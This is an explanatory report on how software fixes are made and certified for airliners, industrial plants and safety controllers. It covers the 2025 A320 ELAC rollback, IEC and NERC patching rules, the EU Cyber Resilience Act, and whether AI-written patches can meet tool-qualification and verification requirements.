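On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the US investigators' preliminary report, reposted in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). France's investigation agency, the BEA, adds in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The dive probably happened as control switched from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers move the surfaces that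 pitch and roll the aircraft.

On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Airbus traced the problem to one type of elevator aileron computer (ELAC) running software version L104 in an alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025). Earlier versions on the same hardware were not affected. Airbus told airlines to go back to version L103+ before the next flight.

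EASA made this compulsory the same day with *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which took effect at 23:59 UTC on November 29. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevators, which control pitch, far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a maintenance base. EASA skipped its full consultation because of the danger, and the FAA issued a matching order that day.

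Airbus estimated three hours of work per aircraft. On aircraft that could load software directly, technicians switched off one ELAC, loaded L103+ onto the other, checked its part number and repeated the steps for the other computer. On the rest, they had to replace both computers. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* describes the fix as essentially reversing a recent update.

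Airbus reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the work by December 1. At three hours each, 6,000 aircraft would take roughly 18,000 hours of labour. The work took a weekend because many airlines and maintenance bases did it at the same time. In the US, the order covered 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 had a configuration that might need the work, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The agency put the labour cost at $255 per aircraft, not counting parts.

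The recall was fast because Airbus did not have to write or certify a new program. Airbus already had the certification evidence for L103+, which the computers had run before. The diagnosis took much longer than the repair, with 29 days between the JetBlue incident and the order, so writing patches faster would have saved little time.

Because returning to L103+ was easy, the regulators could also act before they were sure of the cause. EASA called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and the US investigation was still open in January 2026. If the only remedy had been an untested patch, EASA would have had to choose between grounding the aircraft, accepting the known risk and accepting the patch's unknown risk.

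Some of the paperwork took until July 2026, when EASA replaced the emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which allows other suitable computers as well as L103+ and clarifies the changes airlines must make to the flight manual.

Different companies can also control different parts. Thales makes the ELAC but told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). An AI agent with access to only one company's code might therefore be unable to see or fix the whole problem.

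### Keeping an approved version to return to

Manufacturers and airlines can prepare for a bad update by keeping the previous version approved, compatible with current hardware and ready to load. Boeing's 737 MAX shows why compatibility matters. A fault in its flight management software can disable an automatic navigation function during some aborted landings, when the pilots are already busy.

The Canadian airline WestJet told Boeing about the fault in November 2024, but Boeing did not tell other customers for nearly two years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*. In October 2026 the FAA decided the fault was not a safety concern, because pilots keep full control and get clear warnings. Boeing was still developing a permanent fix and had given airlines interim procedures, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*.

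Ostrower (2026) found in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* that US airlines had already avoided the newer software, U14, for years because of this and other glitches. They stayed with U13, which is almost a decade old. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 can use either version, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reports that Boeing went back to older software to keep delivering aircraft. But the MAX 7 and MAX 10 run only on U14, so their owners have no earlier version to return to.

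The airlines' choice also shows that approval does not guarantee installation. They judged U14's glitches to be worse than the faults they already knew in U13. If Boeing released a security patch only for U14, the airlines would have to accept those glitches to get it.

An AI-written patch would be less risky if the airline could go back to an approved earlier version when the patch caused trouble. In the break-even calculation for the pumps, a failure that staff can quickly reverse does less harm, which favours patching sooner. Being able to go back helps less with faults that first appear in flight, when nobody can reload the flight control software.

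Going back to an earlier version also works only if the flaw was introduced after that version. The A320 problem came with L104, so L103+ did not have it. Security flaws are often much older, like those in the EPICS control software. If the datalink unit's parser has been faulty since its first release, every approved version has the flaw. The airline would then have to filter messages to the unit or switch the unit off until the manufacturer got a new version approved.

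## How are fixes made to industrial control and plant safety systems?

In most factories, refineries and power stations, no regulator approves each software fix. The owner decides when to install it, guided by engineering standards and a few binding rules, and often has to wait until the plant next stops. Airlines can load new software overnight, but a refinery may run for several years between planned shutdowns.

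### The layers of a plant

In a pressurized chemical reactor, for example, a gauge measures the pressure and a valve controls how fast the ingredients flow in. A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads the gauge many times a second and adjusts the valve. Operators monitor the pressure on computers, usually running Windows, and can change the PLC's target pressure.

A separate safety instrumented system has its own gauge, controller and shut-off valve. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, the system stops the flow, which engineers call a trip. Designers keep it apart from the PLC so that one fault cannot both cause the overpressure and disable the protection.

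| Layer | What a software update usually involves |
|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators (gauges, valves) | A technician updates each device, and the plant cannot rely on it meanwhile |
| PLC | The controller restarts, which may interrupt the process |
| Operator stations | Staff restart one screen while operators use another |
| Safety instrumented system | The process stops, or runs without part of its protection, and engineers test the trip again afterwards |

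### Why patches wait for an outage

When a programmable logic controller (PLC) restarts, the valves it controls may close, open or stay where they are. In a continuous process, a restart can therefore mean stopping the whole plant. Stopping and restarting the plant is hazardous because temperatures and pressures pass through ranges that operators seldom see. Some plants have a second controller that takes over during an update, but they have no backup controller while the update is under way.

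Plant owners save updates for planned outages. The Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia refuels each reactor every other year, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Hatch Nuclear Power Station Prepping for Refueling, Maintenance Outage*. The plant planned to upgrade its turbine and generator controls during one of these outages, which was due to start in February 2008 and last about a month.

Certification also slows patching. Lee (2026) notes in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* that operational technology is often certified to run only with a defined set of software.

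Much of the wait adds no evidence that a patch is safe. A manufacturer might verify a patch in one month, but the owner then waits another 23 months for the plant to shut down before installing it. With the invented failure rates from the pump example, waiting two years is less safe than installing the untested patch today if attackers successfully attack more than about one in 1,000 controllers each year. An extra shutdown after the first month would often be safer than either choice, but the owner would lose production.

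### Changing a safety system under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

IEC 61511 applies the approach of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, to process plants such as refineries. Both divide the life of a safety system into phases, from hazard analysis through design, installation and operation to removal. Anyone who changes the system must go back to the earliest phase the change affects and work forward from there.

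How far back the work must go depends on the change. If engineers want to raise the reactor's trip limit from 10 bar to 11, they must return to the hazard analysis and check whether the vessel can withstand the extra pressure. If the safety controller has the same faulty parser as the infusion pump, its manufacturer must return to the software requirements and add the missing length limit. A plant receiving the corrected software can start at a later phase, but it must still install the software properly and test the trip.

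The checks that IEC 61508 recommends for a change depend on the safety integrity level. For every level, its 2010 edition highly recommends an impact analysis and verifying the changed module again. From level 2 upwards, it also highly recommends verifying the other affected modules. At levels 3 and 4, the manufacturer would normally either validate the complete system again or run regression tests on it.

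IEC 61511 also requires the plant's owner to analyse a change's effect on safety, have the plan assessed by a team that includes an experienced person from outside the project, and authorise the change before anyone starts work. In the United States, plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals must also by law follow a "management of change" process. They must write down the technical basis for a change and its effect on safety, and train the affected staff before restarting. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt, but new software that behaves differently is hard to describe as equivalent.

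### The Hatch shutdown of 2008

People may not think to do an impact analysis before installing an update. Krebs (2008) reported that on March 7, 2008, an engineer installed an update on a computer on the Hatch nuclear plant's business network, and the plant's Unit 2 reactor went into an emergency shutdown that lasted 48 hours.

The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to keep the data on the two systems the same. When the computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel, according to a passage Garabito quotes in *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant*.

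The reactor's protection system shut the plant down, as designed, when it lost information it needed. But the plant, which generates about 900 megawatts, lost roughly 43,000 megawatt-hours of output. The operating company said the engineer had not known that a restart on the business side would reset the control system. Staff later removed the network connections between the affected machines.

The business computer was outside the safety system's certified baseline, so following a procedure that covered only changes to that baseline would not have revealed the danger. An AI agent that automatically patches office computers could miss the same kind of danger unless it knows which of them exchange data with the plant.

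### Patch management under IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems. Part 2-3, first published as guidance in 2015, divides patching work between the equipment supplier and the plant owner.

When Microsoft releases a Windows patch, for example, the supplier of the operator stations tests it with its own software and marks it as approved, not approved or not applicable. The owner then tests the approved patch on its own configuration, decides whether to authorise it, and schedules the installation. Part 2-3 also defines a file format for suppliers' lists of tested patches, so owners can automatically compare these lists with an inventory of their machines.

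The owner may decline or postpone a patch if the owner controls the risk in another way. An agent could greatly speed up the inventory and the comparison, but the supplier's tests, the owner's tests and the wait for an outage would take as long as before.

### Where safety and security conflict

Safety engineers trust a system more the longer it runs unchanged. IEC 61511 lets a plant justify its choice of a device partly by the device's record in earlier use, and a new software version can make part of that record irrelevant. But security engineers expect attackers to know more of the old version's flaws each year.

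Ordinary security measures can be dangerous in a control room. Locking a computer after five wrong passwords makes it more secure in an office, but in a control room it could shut out an operator who mistypes a password during an emergency and needs the screen immediately.

The calculations behind the safety integrity levels show the conflict most clearly. For a safety function that acts only occasionally, each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that the function fails when the plant needs it:

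| Level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose the reactor's pressure gets dangerously high once every ten years, and a level 2 trip fails one time in 500. Engineers multiply the two and expect an explosion once every 5,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. An attacker who can reach both systems would disable the trip first and then raise the pressure. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 100 each year, attacks would cause an explosion about once a century, however reliable the hardware is.

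A careless patch can also make the trip more likely to fail. If a patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of silently disabling the trip, the probability of failure rises from 0.002 to about 0.003, which is still within level 2. For a level 3 trip that fails one time in 5,000, the same patch raises the probability from 0.0002 to about 0.0012, which is too high for level 3. These figures are only illustrative, because IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic and does not let engineers assign such a number to software. It calls for a more rigorous process at higher levels instead. But the example shows why a patch that is good enough for an operator's screen may be unacceptable in a safety controller.

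To reconcile rapid security fixes with safety certification, practitioners mostly keep fast changes away from the safety system. They patch firewalls and operator stations often, and leave the safety controller unchanged until an outage. IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, supports this division. Security specialists maintain a protected environment around the safety system, safety engineers rely on that environment in their analysis, and each group checks that its measures do not undermine the other's. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 also requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. Because the safety analysis relies on the protected environment, it needs to be reviewed whenever someone finds a way through that environment.

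### The Triton attack of 2017

In August 2017, Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric shut down part of the process at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia for no obvious reason. Investigators found that attackers had taken over a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. The attackers had used it to run malware, later named Triton, that sent the controllers new code.

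The attackers used the same route as an engineer making an authorised change. Each controller had a physical key switch and accepted new programs only with the key in the "program" position, where staff had left it. Triton then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' built-in software to gain full control.

The redundant processors in the controllers detected a fault in the new code and shut down the plant. The security firm FireEye thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage. If the code had worked, the attackers could have prevented the controllers from shutting down the plant in an emergency.

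Faster patching would not have stopped the first step, because the controllers were designed to accept new programs. Turning the keys back to "run" would have stopped it without new software. Schneider later advised doing that, locking the cabinets and isolating the safety network.

An autonomous defender could patch a safety controller at any hour only if the controller's key were always left in the "program" position. This would fix some flaws faster, but it would also leave open the route that Triton used. Safety controllers should keep the protection of requiring a person to walk to the cabinet and turn a key.

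### Deadlines for the North American grid

Large electricity companies in North America must follow rules that set deadlines. NERC, the body responsible for the grid's reliability, writes these standards, and the energy regulator FERC approves them in the United States. The CIP-007 standard covers patches, and CIP-010 covers configuration changes. Their main requirements apply to systems that could have a medium or high impact on the grid.

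| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Evaluate newly released security patches | At least every 35 days |
| Install each applicable patch, or write or revise a mitigation plan | Within 35 days of the evaluation |
| Carry out the mitigation plan | By the date the company sets in the plan |
| Update the record of the baseline after a change | Within 30 days |
| Check for unauthorised changes to the baseline | At least every 35 days, for high-impact systems |

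Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026) shows that the two patching periods run one after the other. If a supplier releases a patch the day after an evaluation, the company can take almost 70 days to install it or write a mitigation plan. The plan describes how the company will deal with the vulnerability in the meantime, for example by blocking a network port until the next outage. The company must make a decision about every patch but doesn't have to install it. The standard doesn't limit how long a plan can last, although a senior manager or a delegate must approve any extension.

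Neither period starts if a vulnerability has no patch. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) notes that the requirement covers only vulnerabilities that a company learns about through a released patch, and advises companies to track the others too. This gap matters more now that AI agents can find flaws faster than suppliers can release approved fixes.

CIP-010 resembles the change control that manufacturers follow. A company covered by the standard records a baseline of the operating system, other software, open network ports and installed patches. It must authorise each change, work out beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and confirm afterwards that they still work. It must also check where new software came from and that nobody has altered it. For high-impact systems, it normally tests the change first. These systems are also checked for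 changes every 35 days, so if an autonomous defender changed one without authorisation, the next check should flag the change as it would an intruder's.

The versions in force are CIP-007-6 and CIP-010-4. FERC (2026) approved revised standards effective May 26, 2026, and companies must comply from 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The revised standards allow for virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several simulated computers. Virtualisation could make patching easier, because engineers can test a patch on a copy of a simulated computer and quickly restore the old version.

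### When a nuclear plant needs prior approval

NERC's *CIP-007-7* states that the grid standards do not apply to nuclear plant systems that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates under a separate cybersecurity rule. That rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires plants to protect these systems but sets no deadline in days for patching.

Another rule, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out which changes need the NRC's approval first. Under the version the NRC adopted in 1999, the plant's engineers compare a proposed change with the safety analysis that the plant's licence is based on. The plant needs a licence amendment if the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. The criteria include a more than minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or of a malfunction in important equipment, and the possibility of an accident or malfunction of a kind the analysis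 did not consider. An amendment can take about a year. For other changes, the plant keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

Redundant systems make the last criterion difficult for software. A reactor may have four identical channels that each measure the water level, so that one can fail without harm. If all four run the same software, one bad patch can disable them together. An older safety analysis that assumed single failures may not cover that result, and the patch would then need prior approval through an amendment. Engineers can avoid this by showing that such a common failure is very unlikely, which is easier for a small, simple, thoroughly tested change.

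The test also helps only if someone realises that the change affects the reactor, and nobody at Hatch did. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so plants need to check these criteria against the current regulations.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted in October 2024, puts duties on manufacturers. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, including PLCs, industrial sensors and control software, according to OT Security Notes' *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It excludes medical devices and certified aviation products because other EU laws already regulate their security. The Act therefore covers the reactor's PLC but not the infusion pump or the airliner's datalink unit.

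The European Union requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" in relation to the risk, but sets no deadline in days. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must supply security updates separately from new features. This helps plants, because an update that only fixes a flaw needs a smaller impact analysis than one that also redesigns the operator's screen.

The Act does not require a plant to install the update. It also exempts products for industrial settings from its rule on automatic updates where an update could interfere with operations. A manufacturer may therefore release a patch long before most of its customers can stop their plants to install it. In justified cases, the manufacturer can delay publishing details of a fixed vulnerability until users have had a chance to install the patch, although attackers can still compare the old and new versions to find the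 vulnerability.

A change counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects the product's compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The manufacturer must then treat the modified product as new and assess it again. A security update that only lowers risk normally doesn't count, even if it changes how the product works. The length check in the PLC's parser would probably count as an ordinary security update.

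An update's size does not determine whether it is a substantial modification under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under non-binding guidance the European Commission issued in July 2026, even a security update can be one if it introduces risks the manufacturer had not foreseen, for example by adding an interface that outsiders can reach. A manufacturer that added a remote connection so that an AI agent could patch its PLCs might therefore be making a substantial modification. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the manufacturer would not have to repeat tests on parts the change does not affect.

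Since September 11, 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other protection available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The main duties, including the duty to patch, start on December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

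Products sold before that date must meet the main requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later. Since plants often keep controllers for decades, much of their equipment will remain exempt from the duty to patch, although the reporting duty covers it. Manufacturers had worried that one update to an old product might force them to make the whole product comply. Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) reports that only the substantially modified part must comply, which removes a reason to leave old products unpatched.

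### Does internet exposure matter more than patching?

Patrick Miller advises making controllers harder to reach, starting by taking them off the public internet. Writing for Ampyx Cyber in December 2026, he points out that owners control the answer to only one of the four questions in CISA's patching directive, the one about exposure.

Operators still have many industrial control systems to take off the public internet. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) counted an average of 134,000 internet-connected machines running industrial control services in early 2026, about 4% more than in 2024. Censys, a company that scans the internet, corrected its figures in August after finding that some of the machines were probably not real industrial devices. Its rival Bitsight found about 170,000 devices a month in 2025, according to PT Security's *Bitsight* (2026). The companies look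 for different signs of a control system, so their totals are more useful for following trends than for finding the true number.

Attacks on American water systems in July 2026 support Miller's argument. Attackers reached PLCs that were open to the internet, changed the passwords to lock operators out, and altered network addresses to disconnect the controllers. Some utilities had to run equipment by hand and tell residents to boil their water, according to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), which cites alerts from CISA and other agencies. In Minnesota alone, attackers targeted more than 30 community systems and briefly shut down the well and treatment plant in Braham, according to Cheek's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (2026).

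Many older controllers carry out commands without checking who sent them, so for an attacker who can reach it, a fully patched controller can be as easy to disrupt as an unpatched one. Removing the connection an attacker would use protects against both this and undiscovered flaws, without changing the certified software.

The attacks involved only systems that anyone could reach, and exposed controllers are often unpatched too, so these cases do not prove that patches matter less in general. Miller, Censys and Cisco, where Lee works, also sell services or equipment for controlling exposure.

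Isolation is also hard to maintain. Lee warns that staff and contractors bridge supposedly isolated networks to move data or make a quick repair, and that these temporary links tend to become permanent. CISA warned in July that suppliers and contractors sometimes install cellular modems that never appear in the owner's records. About 70% of the exposed machines that Censys counted are on consumer and mobile networks, where the address is often registered to the phone company, so a researcher who finds a controller there may have no way to warn the plant.

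An attacker who gets into the business network by another route, such as a stolen password, can then look for controllers from the inside. Triton's attackers moved through the plant's network to the engineering workstation. At Hatch, a computer with no reported exposure to the internet still stopped a reactor. Miller cites a warning from Britain's NCSC that poorly divided networks help AI agents once they are inside.

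For most plants, closing internet connections is still the better first step, because it takes hours or days and does not require a shutdown. This lowers the risk of an attack until the next outage, provided someone keeps checking for new connections. The plant should still install the verified patch during that outage, because one of the closed connections may be open again before the following one, which is perhaps years later.

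## How do regulators treat a change written by AI?

Regulators have published far more about AI inside products than about AI that writes a product's ordinary code. Under existing standards, a manufacturer needs the same evidence for a change whether an engineer or an AI agent wrote it. The manufacturer needs more evidence if it relies on a tool's output without fully checking that output, and a language model is unlikely to meet the extra requirements.

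### AI in the product and AI as the author

Suppose one infusion pump uses a language model to suggest doses, and a second contains only ordinary code, including a parser length check that an AI agent wrote. The first pump's model runs at the bedside and may give a bad answer in a case nobody tested. The second pump's length check is a few lines of C that engineers can read and test like any others.

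In August 2026, FDA released its latest statement, a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. An agent that repairs a parser in a pump's software but plays no part in running the pump falls outside that definition.

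*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) groups the paper's 26 questions by topic, including risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring afterwards and AI agents. FDA suggests grading a device on two scales, one for how independently it acts and the other for how much harm a wrong output could do (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The Chamber supports the idea but wants clearer criteria for placing a device on each scale. FDA explained in its press release that it would then assess a device's competence roughly as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

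FDA's discussion paper is not binding. The agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy in it. Observers had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that this draft is now among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, along with final guidance on devices that contain AI.

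In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper and the FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI also deal mainly with machine learning inside aircraft and other aviation systems.

The EU AI Act applies its strictest product rules to AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, and that need assessment by a notified body. A pump that runs ordinary code is not an AI system, even if an AI wrote some of that code, so those rules do not cover it. The Act also treats AI used as a safety component in water, gas and electricity supply as high-risk, but a recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An AI system that autonomously defends a water utility against cyberattacks might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

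For industrial systems, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Voting on the third edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to its standards catalogue entry (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft sorts AI into technology classes. It directly covers Class I, which is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and according to BSI, the British standards body, the draft allows it only in combination with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

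Ladkin wrote in 2025 that nobody he knew who was working on the third edition could see how a deep neural network would meet its software requirements. Many of them were working on 22440, which is meant to cover such networks as enclosed modules in a larger system, so it too treats AI as a component. But the draft third edition also sets requirements for the tools engineers use to develop a safety system, according to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*. Those requirements would apply to an AI that writes ordinary code.

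### Do the standards require a human author?

Trade articles often suggest that regulated software needs a human author. Pradeep (2026), in *When the Code Your AI Wrote Fails a Patient*, writes that every line of a regulated product traditionally has an owner and that AI breaks this chain of evidence from the start. Pradeep works for BotGauge AI, which sells automated testing.

The standards already allow code that no person wrote. Engineers can draw a control function as a diagram and have a program turn it into source code. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, explains in its informational paper *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) how a manufacturer can use such a generator under DO-178C, even for level A software and even if nobody compares the code with the diagram. For industrial systems, The 61508 Association's checklist for assessors (2023) allows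 code generated from a formally verified design model.

The rules about people concern responsibility and checking. In the Association's checklist, the development plan must name the people responsible for each role, and the people who write the safety requirements must be the ones the plan specifies. The second rule is the closest the checklist comes to regulating authorship, and it applies to the requirements, not the code. If an agent adds the missing length limit to a safety controller's requirements, a named engineer would probably have to adopt the text as their own.

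The assessor also looks for a record of each change, the reason for it and who authorised it. Staff must be competent, a requirement the third edition makes more detailed, according to the catalogue entry for IEC (2026). In aviation, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) makes the applicant responsible for doing the planned work and producing the evidence. An aircraft maker cannot pass that responsibility to an AI company.

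Ladkin is right that the standards make no special provision for code from a language model. A manufacturer may still use such code if it can supply all the other evidence.

The rules on independent verification fit AI authors badly. DO-178C defines it as checking by someone other than the developer, and allows tools to do the equivalent. When one engineer writes a patch and another reviews it, two people have thought about the problem, but if an AI agent writes the patch, the engineer who instructed it counts as someone other than the developer. The company can then meet the wording with only one person involved. A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute for a second person, because it may make the same mistake.

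### Tool qualification in aviation

Tool qualification shows that people need not fully check a tool's output. In aviation, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces, reduces or automates work that DO-178C requires, and if nobody verifies its output by other means. Most compilers need no qualification, because engineers test the program the compiler produces.

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, has five tool qualification levels (TQLs). A tool at TQL-1 must meet 76 objectives, while one at TQL-5 must meet 14. The level depends on what the tool does and on the assurance level of the aircraft software.

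| What the tool does | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and the result also replaces other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle row covers, for example, a tool that proves a program can never overflow its memory, if the manufacturer then skips some of its usual tests. A tool that only checks code against a style standard belongs in the last row. The testing company LDRA also puts its own test suite in the last row, so the suite is always TQL-5.

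An AI agent that reviews patches is easier to qualify than one that writes them. The airliner's datalink unit has level C software, so an agent that patched it would need tool qualification level 3 (TQL-3) if nobody verified the patch, and no qualification if engineers verified it fully. An agent that only reviewed patches would need TQL-5 at most. At that level the manufacturer does not have to show how the tool was built, which helps when the developer of a commercial model keeps its training methods secret.

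### Tools in industry and medicine

IEC 61508 has three classes of tool, as EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, explains:

- T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the executable program.
- T2 tools, such as test generators and static analysers, can miss a fault but cannot create one.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program and can introduce a fault.

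An AI agent that writes patches would be a T3 tool. The company would need evidence that the agent conforms to its specification or documentation, and would have to qualify each new version.

EL-Sayed, of the certification company UL Solutions, criticises the current edition for not matching its tool requirements to the safety integrity level. In the draft third edition, the requirements depend on that level and on how people catch the tool's errors. In the version EL-Sayed presented in 2024, a code generator with the greatest effect on safety needs the highest of four confidence levels if nobody checks for its errors. It needs level 3 if engineers check something derived from the output, and level 1 if they check the output itself.

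For the parser patch, reading the new lines would count as checking the output itself, while testing the compiled program would probably count as checking something derived from it. IEC (2025) makes a similar distinction in its draft definitions, under which verification is direct only if it depends on no other software tool. A manufacturer that replaced code review with automatic tests would therefore need more evidence about the agent. The details of the draft may have changed before the final vote.

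FDA has no numbered classes. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) recommends that manufacturers test their production and quality management software according to the risk if it fails. Manufacturers can apply this approach to AI tools used for those purposes, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*. An AI that sorts problem reports by urgency might be one example. But the guidance does not relax the verification and validation of the pump's own software. Craven (2025) noted in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the previous version left some concerns about validating certain tools unaddressed.

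### Why a language model is hard to qualify

To qualify a tool, its user first writes operational requirements that state what the tool must do, then checks that they are complete and tests the tool against them in the environment where engineers will use it (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*). At the stricter levels, the tool's developer must also describe how it can fail and how it responds.

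A requirement to write a correct patch is much harder to test than a requirement for a diagram-to-code generator, such as "every addition block produces an addition with an overflow check". The correct patch differs for each flaw, and someone has to work it out before testing.

A language model's output can also vary, because the model usually selects each word partly at random. It may write `>` in one attempt at the pump's length check and `>=` in the next. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed manufacturers to qualify only tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. The FAA still lets companies use DO-178B's tool process for some older software. An engineer can reduce the randomness or turn it off, but a small change in the wording of a request may still produce a different patch.

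Many companies use models over the internet, where the model's developer can update or withdraw them. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that each new version would need another lengthy and expensive qualification. Under the 61508 Association's checklist, manufacturers should also keep their development tools under configuration control, which is difficult if the tool runs on someone else's server. A manufacturer could download an open model and freeze it, but would then have to keep using an ageing model or repeat the qualification for each replacement.

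A good track record could also give reviewers confidence, but it takes a lot of evidence. If an agent gets a fraction *p* of its patches wrong, and its errors are independent, the chance of *n* correct patches in a row is about e^(−*np*). To be 95% confident that fewer than one patch in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 patches and find no errors. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers took a person-week to check about 55. At that pace, 3,000 patches would take one person more than a year, and the count would start again with each new version of the agent. Current agents make mistakes so often that they would probably fail this test within the first few dozen patches.

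### How much time an unqualified agent saves

A manufacturer can avoid all these problems by fully checking the agent's output, but the checking limits how much time the agent saves.

The senior engineer interviewed by Borg and colleagues estimated that a normal fault takes about a person-week, including four hours of impact analysis. The other figures in this table are invented to show how the time saved depends on what the agent does.

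| Work | Without AI | Agent writes the patch | Agent drafts everything, people check it | Same, with a qualified tool doing half the review and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause and write the fix | 8 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Impact analysis | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Requirements, tests and documents | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Independent review and testing | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Approval and records | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
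| Total | 40 | 33 | 22 | 16 |

An agent that writes only the patch saves seven hours, but that saving is lost if reviewers need eight more hours because nobody can explain the agent's choices. Drafting the documents saves more time than writing the patch, and the next biggest saving comes from a trusted checking tool. The tool does not have to be an AI, since DO-330 discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one.

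These are hours of labour and leave out any wait for test equipment or a plant outage.

### Should AI-written changes need extra evidence?

One view is that if a patch meets its requirements and passes independent checks, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it, because a pump running the patch will work equally well. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's account of DO-178C supports this view for tools, because a manufacturer that verifies a tool's output by other means does not have to qualify the tool. Singling out AI could also make manufacturers less careful with code written by people, which has faults too.

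Pradeep disagrees and wants manufacturers to treat AI-written code as a separate category. They would label it in their records, review it more thoroughly, test it in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it after release. Pradeep's example is a function that reads data files and silently drops records containing an unusual combination of characters. The combination occurs in 0.01% of real records but in none of the test data. A manufacturer would need to test about 30,000 randomly chosen real records to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

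This is a real danger, and the pump's length check has the same kind of fault. But a person could write either function, so the example is a stronger reason to improve testing of all code than to make a special rule for AI.

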